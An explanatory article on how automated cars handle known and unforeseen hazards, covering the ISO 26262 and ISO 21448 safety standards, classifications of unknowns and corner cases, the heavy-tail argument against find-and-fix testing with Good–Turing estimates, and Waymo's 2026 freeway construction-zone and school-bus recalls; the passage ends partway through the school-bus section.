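# Resilience to unknown unknowns in automated driving

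## How an automated car drives and how its known failures are handled

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task for some period without a human driver. Its most visible use is in robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Engineers make these systems safe largely by listing known failure sources, which are faults, limitations and situations that they have identified and can design and test against. Each one gets its own measure, such as a second power supply in case the first fails, or a heater in case ice covers a lens. Cars also meet hazards that are not on the list and have no specific measure. Research on resilience to these unknown unknowns studies how a car can keep harm low and return to service when something goes wrong for a reason its designers did not foresee.

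### One braking decision

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. Thirty metres ahead, a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans.

Most automated cars observe such a scene with several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and shape, so they can pick up a traffic light or the writing on a sign, but they need light, and distance must be inferred from their images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with distances accurate to a few centimetres, by day or night, though fog and spray scatter the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, works better in bad weather and measures speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency, but its picture is much coarser. Some designs leave out lidar or radar. Every combination has gaps. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that not every radar pulse produces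 a return, that no sensor has infinite range and that some objects lie behind others. The car therefore drives by an internal model of the world built from incomplete and noisy data.

Detection software marks the part of the image or point cloud where something stands out, and classification labels it, here as "pedestrian". Tracking links the detections over time to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian may be over the next few seconds, such as across the lane, stopped in the middle or back at the kerb. Planning compares the car's possible paths with those predictions and the traffic rules, and in this case selects hard braking. Control converts the selected path into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects both many times a second.

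Suppose the chain takes half a second and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car covers about 7 metres before the brakes act and then v²/2a = 13.9²/12, or roughly 16 metres, while braking, so it stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian. If detection comes one second later, the car travels another 14 metres at full speed and hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. This can happen even if prediction, planning and control work perfectly, because they act only on what perception has delivered.

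Learned models now do much of this work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, describes deep neural networks used in perception, prediction and planning, most commonly in perception. A neural network learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For a network that labels every pixel of an image, the paper describes the number of possible mappings from input to output as too vast "to be comprehended or exhaustively analyzed".

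End-to-end designs merge the steps into one learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path or even steering and braking commands. Vision-language-action models, a recent family of these designs, build on models trained with images and text and produce driving actions. Merging the steps avoids the loss of information between modules and lets training adjust the whole system at once. It also leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect, so after a collision with a pedestrian, it can be hard to tell whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and planned badly.

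### Where the car may drive, and who takes over

No developer offers an automated car for all roads in all weather. Developers design each system for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain, such as the streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, day and night, without snow. ISO (2022), the international standards body, adds that these conditions can include the state of the system itself, such as its computing capacity.

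Human operators kept older machines within their limits, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that a car without a driver has to do this for itself. It should refuse a trip that leads outside its domain, and it also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside the domain. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to the system, so the domain as written can include circumstances that nobody considered.

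Driving automation is usually graded from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, a driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system also handles its own fallback within a limited operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limit. Driverless robotaxis are level 4, so nobody in the car is ready to take over.

When an automated car cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and usually a stop. The car may stop in a parking bay or in its current lane, and stopping can itself do harm, for instance by blocking a fire engine.

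### ISO 26262: listing the malfunctions

Most work on known failures in cars follows two standards. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and last fully revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. These malfunctions can be random, such as a memory chip failing with age, or systematic, such as a programming error present in every car of the series.

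Analysts begin with what the system is supposed to do and work out what would happen if it did something else. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) lists the techniques that ISO 26262 proposes for identifying these hazards: brainstorming, checklists, quality records, field studies and failure mode analysis, in which analysts examine how each part can fail. They then rate every combination of malfunction and driving situation by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could avert the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. Loss of braking at speed gets a D, which carries the strictest requirements, because it can kill, can happen on almost any trip and leaves the driver little chance to avert the harm.

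The vocabulary of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives an example of a typical safety measure. A system compares the readings of two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. This detects only errors that make the sensors disagree. If both go wrong in the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system does not switch. ISO 26262 calls this common mode failure, and engineers know to look for it.

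The method's third rating is an obvious weak spot for driverless cars, since there is no driver to avert harm. Koopman and Widen call this potentially problematic. They also point out that the whole standard rests on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

### ISO 21448: listing the circumstances

That assumption can fail when the sun is low. Suppose the car in the earlier example is driving west at dusk. If a connector works loose and the camera stops sending images, that is a malfunction covered by ISO 26262. A self-test can detect it, and the car can move to a minimal risk condition. But if the camera is working as specified and the sun saturates part of the image, the pedestrian may be lost in the glare and the detection software may report an empty road. The car then keeps driving, and no self-test reports a fault because nothing has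 malfunctioned.

ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (2022), covers this second case, in which a system creates hazards despite having none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives a similar example, a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle under certain lighting.

The glare is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that turns a limitation of a fault-free system into hazardous behaviour. The limitation may be in a component, such as the camera's poor tolerance of extreme contrast, or in the specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody wrote it into the requirements. In either case, the trigger produces a wrong output somewhere in the chain, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously. Harm follows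 if somebody is in the way and nothing intervenes. Some wrong outputs don't lead to dangerous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that encounters an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. If it mistakes the sign for another one that also requires a stop, the car still stops and no harm results.

How much a triggering condition matters depends on the scene. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested vision-language-action models under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Average error in the planned path was also a poor guide, because two disturbances with the same average can differ in how often they cause severe deviations.

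The border between the two standards is less clear than the sun example suggests, and ISO concedes that one could regard such limitations as systematic faults. Koopman and Widen report a crash that could fall under either standard. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus, which bends in the middle. Its sensors had detected the rear half, but the tracking software ignored that half and used the front half instead, so the car ran into the back of the bus. An engineer could classify this as a programming error or as a specification that overlooked articulated buses, but in both cases someone has to think of such buses.

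Dangerous vehicle behaviours, unlike their causes, form a fairly short list: too little braking, braking for no reason, and leaving the lane. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore starts with the behaviours when analysing the hazards of a level 3 system. This initial analysis serves both standards and sets causes aside, on the ground that no potential cause can be ruled out for most hazardous behaviours. Rain, for example, makes weak braking more likely but does not change the consequences of the resulting collision, so it can be considered later. The rest of ISO 21448 is mostly about the open-ended list of causes.

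### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table below numbers the resulting areas as in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The low-sun cases are illustrations.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Low-sun illustration |
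|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | The sun stands behind the car, and tests show that detection holds up |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The sun stands straight ahead and hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| 3 | No | Yes | A new glass façade throws the sun into a camera that faces away from it, and hides a pedestrian |
| 4 | No | No | Sunlight flickers through a row of trees; nobody tested this, but detection copes |

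The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Developers know the hazards in area 2, so they can add a sensor that glare does not affect, or restrict the system, for example by keeping it off certain westbound roads at dusk. ISO 21448 also includes handing control to the driver as a remedy, but this is not possible in a car without one. Once tests show that a remedy works, the scenario counts as area 1.

Engineers have to search for area 3 scenarios because they do not yet know of them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes such a search in simulation. Software generates layouts with obstructions, clutter and narrow passages, and flags a layout as area 3 when the simulated navigation system breaks a safety limit. Engineers then know of the scenario, so it moves to area 2, and they work on a remedy that will move it to area 1.

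Such a search can find only scenarios built from factors that someone coded into its generator. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) separates scenarios that are unknown because they contain an unknown factor from those that combine known factors, such as glare and a slippery road, in an unknown way. A generator is well suited to the second kind, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty factors that are each either present or absent allow more than a billion combinations.

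Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. A developer could therefore remove hundreds of scenarios from area 3 and still leave most of the risk.

### What remains at release

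ISO 21448 does not require an empty area 3. It requires an argument that the residual risk, the risk left after all the safety measures, is acceptably low. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance B that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions:

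B = M / A

Here M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. In a country with 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 such collisions, B is 2 million kilometres, so unwanted braking must not occur more than once in that distance. The developer then has to demonstrate this rate, which for unknown scenarios requires statistical evidence, chiefly from driving on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues report that at higher levels of automation the same derivation gives test distances too long to be feasible. They reviewed the proposed ways of reducing the testing effort and found none that could fully replace road testing.

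Developers also cannot measure how much of area 3 is left. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, note that ISO 21448 suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no metric for the size of the set of hazardous scenarios, and that complete coverage of the real world is impossible. They argue that manufacturers therefore lack a clear basis for deciding when to release a vehicle. Koopman and Widen attribute the difficulty to the standard's assumption that developers can write specifications complete enough for acceptable safety before the cars go into service.

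ISO 21448 requires field monitoring after release, so that newly discovered hazards are added to the list and get their own remedies. These remedies help only from the second encounter with a hazard onwards. The first encounter happens in traffic, in a car that has no measure against the hazard and no driver to compensate. The two standards do not specify what protects people on the road during that first encounter.

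## What makes a hazard an unknown unknown

An unknown unknown is a hazard that is absent from the relevant party's list of possibilities, so no specific measure exists for it. The definition is incomplete unless it names that party. ISO 21448 calls a scenario unknown when it is unknown to the developers. But a car's software can lack any means of recognising a hazard that its developers discussed at length, and a learned model can correctly handle an object that no developer thought of.

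### Unknown to whom

Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), distinguish three parties: the engineers and analysts, the vehicle while it drives, and each learned model inside the vehicle. For each party, they divide everything that could be known into what the party knows, K, and the rest, N. They then classify each thing by whether it lies in K or N and whether the party identifies it. A known known lies in K and the party identifies it, as when a model recognises an object correctly. A known unknown lies in N, but the party is aware of it, as when a monitor flags that a model is uncertain about its input. An unknown known lies in K, but the party fails to identify it. An unknown unknown lies in N, and the party does not identify it.

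A learned model keeps no list, so its "knowledge" is a figure of speech for what its training enables it to get right. With that allowance, the scheme works for all three parties. Madala and Do apply it to a car with cameras and lidar in a crowded city:

| Party | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | It detects a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses the same person in the next | The training data contained nobody in the kind of clothing this pedestrian wears |
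| Vehicle | The lidar detects a pedestrian, but the software gives priority to the cameras, which miss the person | Snow falls in a region where nobody prepared the car for snow |
| Engineers and analysts | They know that pedestrians are of different races but assume, without checking, that the detector works for all of them | A pedestrian wears a reflective costume, which none of them had considered |

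A hazard can be unknown to one party and known to another. In the snow example, the developers had thought of snow but left it out because it was improbable in that region, so it was unknown only to the car. In the flickering detection example, the model can recognise the pedestrian, but the reason it fails in the next frame may be an unknown unknown to the engineers. A gap in one model is also not necessarily a gap in the car, since a traffic-sign detector has no output for pedestrians but another model in the same car does.

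Madala and Do say that a circumstance the engineers have never heard of is also unknown to the car and its models, because nobody could design for it. They also accept that models generalise and sometimes produce the right output for inputs absent from their training. These statements can both be true if "unknown" means that nothing in the design ensures the right response, even if the car happens to produce it. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements of how often models respond correctly in such cases.

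Identifying who or what a hazard is unknown to also helps in choosing a remedy. More training images would help the model recognize the unfamiliar clothing. They would do less for the car that ignores its lidar; that car needs a different rule for combining sensors. The engineers who overlooked the costume need colleagues who might have thought of it, and Madala and Do suggest including staff from different backgrounds and regions.

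### Noise, known gaps and missing factors

Uncertainty about a car's surroundings has several sources, and only one of them produces unknown unknowns. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds, which a speed measurement can illustrate. Many cars calculate their speed from how large their wheels are and how fast they turn. The readings vary slightly from moment to moment, and this randomness is aleatory uncertainty, which a probability distribution describes.

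*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of wheel diameters, which are also not known exactly just after the car starts. A 1% error in the diameter puts a speed estimate of 50 km/h off by 0.5 km/h. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that people are aware of, and measurements during the drive reduce it.

Suppose a car's designers have never heard of ice. When the car brakes on a frozen road, its wheels lock, and the speed calculated from them falls to zero while the car keeps sliding. Measuring wheels on dry roads, however often, would not have warned the designers. Gansch and Adee call this third kind ontological uncertainty, meaning that the model omits a relevant factor altogether, and equate it with the unknown unknown. They illustrate it with a universe of two planets. Newton's laws predict the orbits, and a better account of how each planet's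 mass is distributed improves the prediction. Every observation supports the two-planet model until a third planet, which nobody had included, pulls both off course.

Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between the second and third kinds is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that a known gap makes a model inaccurate and a missing factor makes it incorrect. They also suggest judging by surprise, which one can express formally as conditional entropy, the information about the real system that the model lacks. But calculating entropy requires a probability for each thing the system might do, so it can't be used to measure in advance a factor that no one has identified.

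Unknown unknowns seriously limit risk estimates because a factor that nobody has thought of has no term in the calculation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats only noise and known gaps, and argues that separating them is not crucial because probability theory can quantify both and include them in a risk estimate. Gansch and Adee conclude that the safety argument for a car in open traffic can never completely disregard factors nobody has thought of. They doubt that redundancy copes well with such factors, since designers can build in only what they know. They prefer to learn from observing cars in service, but this does not address the first encounter with an unknown factor.

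### Corner cases

Perception researchers more often speak of corner cases, meaning unusual, new and potentially dangerous situations. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extends an earlier scheme for cameras to radar and lidar, and sorts corner cases into layers by where the problem arises. The examples below are a selection from those reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022).

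| Layer | Level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | A dead camera pixel; a broken mirror in a lidar |
| Sensor | Physical | Dirt on the lens; black cars that vanish from the lidar's point cloud |
| Content | Domain | A move from European to American roads; snow or rain in the radar data |
| Content | Object | An animal; a dust cloud |
| Content | Scene | People pictured on a billboard; a tree lying on the street |
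| Temporal | Scenario | A person breaking a traffic rule; a car accident |

The fourth layer, the method layer, contains failures of the learned method itself, for instance when incomplete training data leaves the model without a basis for its output. People find it much harder to see what a model has failed to learn than to see dirt on a lens.

Researchers have listed every example in this table, so a corner case can be entirely known to engineers. The scheme is useful for checking a list, because a team that has considered only strange objects may notice that it has forgotten strange behaviour. However, *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) points out that many corner cases are by definition missing from the written operational design domain. Engineers can combine each listed condition with every other to find odd combinations, but this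 still misses cases that depend on the order of events, such as a pedestrian who disappears behind a turning car and reappears in the lane.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to defining corner cases by example at all, because the examples come from situations that people find difficult. One earlier classification counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. An input x, such as an image, with its correct label y is a corner case if

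P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They divide these cases in two. In a semantic corner case, a new object appears in a scene that otherwise looks familiar. In a co-variate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole input has changed. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes, an aeroplane on the road is semantic and fog is co-variate. Once engineers add foggy images to the training data, fog stops being a corner case.

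Defined this way, a corner case is nearly the same as an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike the model's training data. An unknown unknown is different from both. A team that collected data only on sunny days knows that rain is out-of-distribution for its model. A street that looks ordinary can also conceal a hazard, such as a child behind a parked van. Schmidt and colleagues treat such hidden hazards separately because the missing information is not in the current image, and they leave the handling of time to future work.

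### Edge cases and four ways to miss them

The industry uses the term "edge case" in conflicting ways. In a workshop talk, the safety engineer Koopman (2018) called edge cases surprises, "the stuff you didn't think of", and warned that simulation and closed-course tests cover only what someone has thought of. That definition depends on what engineers anticipate, whereas his *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) defines an edge case by the training data, as a situation missing from or under-represented in that data, however common it is in the world. Raincoats and safety vests are common, for example, but his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

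In the older usage, an edge case must be rare. Tech Brew, a technology news outlet, reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as those around school buses, are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Under Koopman's newer definition, they can be. He even holds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated car shows by definition that it met an edge case. This makes the term too broad to explain much, since it would cover the crash into the articulated bus, whatever the cause, and would not help predict the next mistake.

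His account of how training data can miss situations is more useful. If the data are plotted as points on a chart, dry days form one cluster and wet days another. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters. The model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, although it requires a different response from either. A frozen or flooded road falls far outside both clusters, where the model has no basis for any response. In each case, the obvious remedy is to collect the missing kind of data.

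Other events fall within the conditions the data was meant to represent but are too rare to have appeared in it. For example, a dry road can be slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares the problem to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million random tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including a winner, and the sample will almost certainly miss the most important outcome. Collecting more data helps slowly, and road hazards may have a heavy tail, in which very many such rare events together account for much of the probability.

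The last route is a new combination of ordinary things, such as a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, they are directing traffic at roadworks, and the car should stop and wait until they turn the sign round to "slow".

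Perception may label a person, a pole and a stop sign in both scenes. Even if all three labels are correct, the car can still make a dangerous decision. If it treats the held sign as fixed, it pauses and then drives into the roadworks, possibly towards oncoming traffic in the only open lane. It could also mistake the fixed sign for a held one and wait for a signal that will never come.

Context usually separates the two scenes, but no single clue is reliable. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility jacket, but the roadworks may be out of sight round a corner. The foot of a held pole may rest on the road surface. A detailed map may show where the permanent signs stand, but maps can be wrong or unavailable. A student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it adds another difficulty, because the software has to give the pedestrian detection priority over the sign detection.

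Human drivers also meet new combinations. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, which helped even though he did not yet know what the hazard was. He then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. Driving between the person and the dog would have caught the leash.

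### Who could have listed it?

The definitions are easier to judge on particular hazards. Ed Olson, the head of the automated-driving company May Mobility, gives Tech Brew the example of somebody carrying a mirrored disco ball down the street. A camera sees fragments of the surroundings in the mirrors, which also deflect many laser pulses away from the lidar. An engineer who knows lidar could have anticipated mirror-like surfaces in general, though perhaps not a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The ball may be an out-of-distribution input for a learned model. The car may still cope, since the person remains visible, and Olson claims that general vision software handles such oddities fairly well. He considers human behaviour harder. Like any published example, the ball is no longer an unknown unknown to people who have read about it.

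The other three cases are less unusual. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) listed driving situations that it considered reasonably foreseeable and said it tested. The first 28, recommended by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, include police officers directing traffic and road workers holding stop signs. The engineers therefore knew about officers' hand signals, although one officer's particular gesture may still be unlike any in the model's training data.

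Waymo's own additions include reduced road friction and "Unanticipated Weather or Lighting Conditions" beyond the vehicle's capability. A flooded road fits the second entry, though any driver who has been through a storm could have listed flooding specifically. The vehicle may still be unable to measure the water's depth, because a puddle and a metre of water look much the same in a camera image. The entry is oddly worded, since it defines a category by the engineers' failure to anticipate what belongs in it. They can attach a general response to such an entry, such as stopping, but no measure specific to floods.

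Any traffic engineer could have listed a power cut that darkens traffic lights as a hazard, but it is harder to foresee how a fleet behaves when many cars meet dark junctions at once and ask the same small staff for help. The AI Incident Database lists reports that Waymo cars added to gridlock during a San Francisco power cut.

Three of the four hazards were thus foreseeable, which supports the common objection that most so-called unknown unknowns are known hazards that somebody neglected. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls expansion without a serious solution to edge cases an accident waiting to happen. Koopman complains that publicity departments use "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news. Madala and Do's scheme also supports the objection. They use the term "unknown knowns" for what engineers overlook despite having the relevant knowledge, and note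 that engineers can do this deliberately, for instance to reduce the scope of the work.

Developers can also lengthen the list. Waymo staged people jumping out of canvas bags and portable toilets, and threw stacks of paper in front of its sensors. Fraunhofer IKS's *Searching for the unknown* describes a method, still in development, that models a car's components at the design stage and traces how uncertainty spreads through them, to expose situations the engineers had not considered. Like a scenario generator, the method can work only with what someone has put into it. Still, a developer who makes no such effort cannot fairly call the resulting surprises unforeseeable.

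A foreseeable category can still contain unforeseen instances. "Unexpected road closure" is on Waymo's list, and engineers can prepare for cones, barriers and police tape. They may not think of a resident who blocks the street with a sofa, or of a closure that begins while the car is already inside it. A post on Safe Autonomy, Koopman's blog, concedes that the approach of ISO 21448 works well when developers know the edge cases or can easily discover them. A driver-assistance system that helps nine times out of ten is still a gain, but a car without a driver also has to handle the tenth case.

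The reply is sound, but a developer who could foresee the category could also have prepared a general response, such as slowing down early, without knowing which instance would come. Whether a particular hazard was unknown or neglected depends on what the party had on record before the event, and published lists are useful evidence of that. Waymo's list shows that the company had police hand signals on record by 2020, but not that its cars could follow them.

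## Why fixing every known failure is not enough

Even a developer who neglected nothing would run into a limit. Koopman calls it the heavy-tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post on his blog, warns that real-world surprises could prevent a "drive/fail/fix" process from ever reaching acceptable safety. In this process, called find-and-fix here, developers drive, observe failures and remove each one. The argument against relying on it has four premises:

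1. The road is an open world, in which new types of hazard keep appearing.
2. These surprises are heavy-tailed, so very many individually rare types together carry much of the risk.
3. Find-and-fix removes only the types of failure that someone has already seen.
4. A fix may not hold.

### An open world

Koopman lists local customs and events that a car trained elsewhere would not have encountered, such as chairs that residents put in the street to reserve parking spaces, closures for foot races, Halloween, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. New customs and events appear every year, so even a complete list would go out of date.

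Developers can limit the types of hazard a vehicle meets by narrowing its operational design domain. A shuttle that circles a fenced site at walking pace meets so few that its developers may come close to listing them all. Commercial robotaxi services, however, are widening their domains. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo opened freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area late in 2025, and extended it to Miami in May 2026 and to Austin in September. Each expansion adds hazards that developers had no reason to list before.

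An automated vehicle can still have a good safety record in an open world if the unlisted hazards are few or extremely rare. The argument that fixing every known failure is not enough therefore depends on how many unlisted hazards there are and how often each one occurs.

### Two tests of a billion miles

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles, so each test log contains about 1,000 surprises. Koopman equates a billion miles with about 25 round trips on every road in the world. For comparison, NHTSA put Waymo's total at 100 million miles in July 2025, and Waymo reported over 270 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, the fleet would need about four more years to reach a billion.

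Koopman's first case has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testers can expect to see each type about ten times. The probability of missing a particular type is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so they will almost certainly see all 100, and the surprises will stop if every fix works.

The second case has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The average number of sightings per type is now 0.01, and testers see about 1% of the types, or 995 of them. Suppose they fix all 995 perfectly. The other 99,005 still occur at a combined rate of

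99,005 / 100 billion miles = 0.99 per million miles,

which is one surprise per 1.01 million miles. A billion miles of testing and almost a thousand successful repairs have improved the car by 1%.

Real surprises probably include both common and rare types. Suppose half of the risk comes from 50 types that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 types that each occur once per 100 billion miles. If each type is fixed after it first appears, the first billion miles of driving eliminate nearly all of the first half, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to about 2.02 million. A second billion miles increases it only to about 2.04 million. Koopman speaks of a ceiling because progress is rapid at first and then almost stops.

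The calculations are correct under their assumptions, but they don't show that the road resembles the second case. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide in the 2018 talk, and in 2026 he still wrote only that the distribution "might be" too heavy-tailed for developers to catch enough rare events. We would expect the same number of surprises in the log in either case, so we can distinguish the two by the number of repeats but not by the overall rate.

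### Estimating what nobody has seen

Biologists who catch insects face a similar problem when they ask how many species they have missed. One answer is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea:

unseen share ≈ types seen exactly once / total sightings

The unseen share is the probability that the next surprise will be of a type not yet in the log. The formula works by treating a randomly chosen logged surprise as if it had come last. If its type appears nowhere else in the log, it would have been new to the testers, so the share of such surprises is a good guess at the probability that the next one will be new.

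In Koopman's first case, hardly any type appears only once among the 1,000 sightings, so the estimate is close to 0. In the second, about 990 sightings are of types seen only once, so the estimate is about 0.99. The next table shows the expected results at different stages of the two tests.

| Test miles | Surprises logged | Types seen, of 100 | Estimated unseen share | Types seen, of 100,000 | Estimated unseen share |
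|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 million | 100 | 63 | 0.37 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 270 million | 270 | 93 | 0.07 | 270 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 0.00 | 995 | 0.99 |

After 10 million miles, nobody could tell the two logs apart, because nearly every surprise in both is new. The difference is obvious at 270 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026.

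The estimate assumes stable conditions. If the fleet moves to another city or onto freeways, the old log describes a different mixture of hazards. The estimate also assumes independent sightings, which fails when several cars drive into the same closed lane on the same night. The analyst would then record many sightings of that type of hazard by counting cars, but only one by counting closures.

The analysts must also agree on what makes two surprises the same type. A coarse scheme could treat all closed lanes as one type, while a finer one could distinguish them by their signs, cones, lighting and road layout. The estimate is 1 if the distinctions are so fine that every surprise is unique, and 0 if all surprises fall into a single category. The scheme therefore has to count two surprises as the same type if one fix would deal with both.

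Find-and-fix can also distort the estimate. If developers in the first case repair each type perfectly after its first sighting and log only failures, every type appears exactly once, and the estimate is 1 even when nothing remains unseen. To avoid this, they have to keep counting encounters with each circumstance after the car has learned to handle it.

Such an estimate could support the residual-risk argument that ISO 21448 requires, but it is unclear whether any developer uses Good–Turing for this purpose. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) develops consistent terms for the standard and aims to break the total risk into parts that developers can validate quantitatively. Good–Turing would need such groundwork because it depends on agreed types.

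Another approach is to search perception data for unknown triggering conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical test to find relations that occur more often than chance would explain, attributes the excess to an unmodelled triggering condition, and adds it to the model. This suits Koopman's first case, in which every hidden cause produces several errors, but not his second, in which most causes appear once or never and so produce no excess for the test to detect.

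### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's experience with closed freeway lanes in 2026 suggests that it is optimistic to assume every fix works perfectly. Waymo described the first part of this experience to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such incursions followed on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

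On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and passengers could no longer take freeway rides.

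On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began installing the update on 16 June, started resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Passengers returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

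The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a second recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three are apparently the ones California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited in an order dated 11 November, which banned driverless Waymo cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. The department also cited an attempt to pass a police traffic break.

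Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service across the country. It filed the second recall on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy. Rivers reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. In the meantime, Waymo is keeping them off freeways.

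The incidents show that neither the April measures nor the June software update eliminated the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. Waymo recorded 13 incursions in April and May and 11 in October and November, but the rates cannot be compared without the freeway miles driven in each period. The autumn incidents may also have had a different cause; Waymo attributed them to unusual circumstances.

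The company had known about closed lanes since at least 2020, when it included "unexpected road closure" in a published list of situations, so they were hardly an unknown unknown. Its developers also observed the hazard repeatedly and had a specific measure in place.

### School buses

A software update created the school bus problem. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September.

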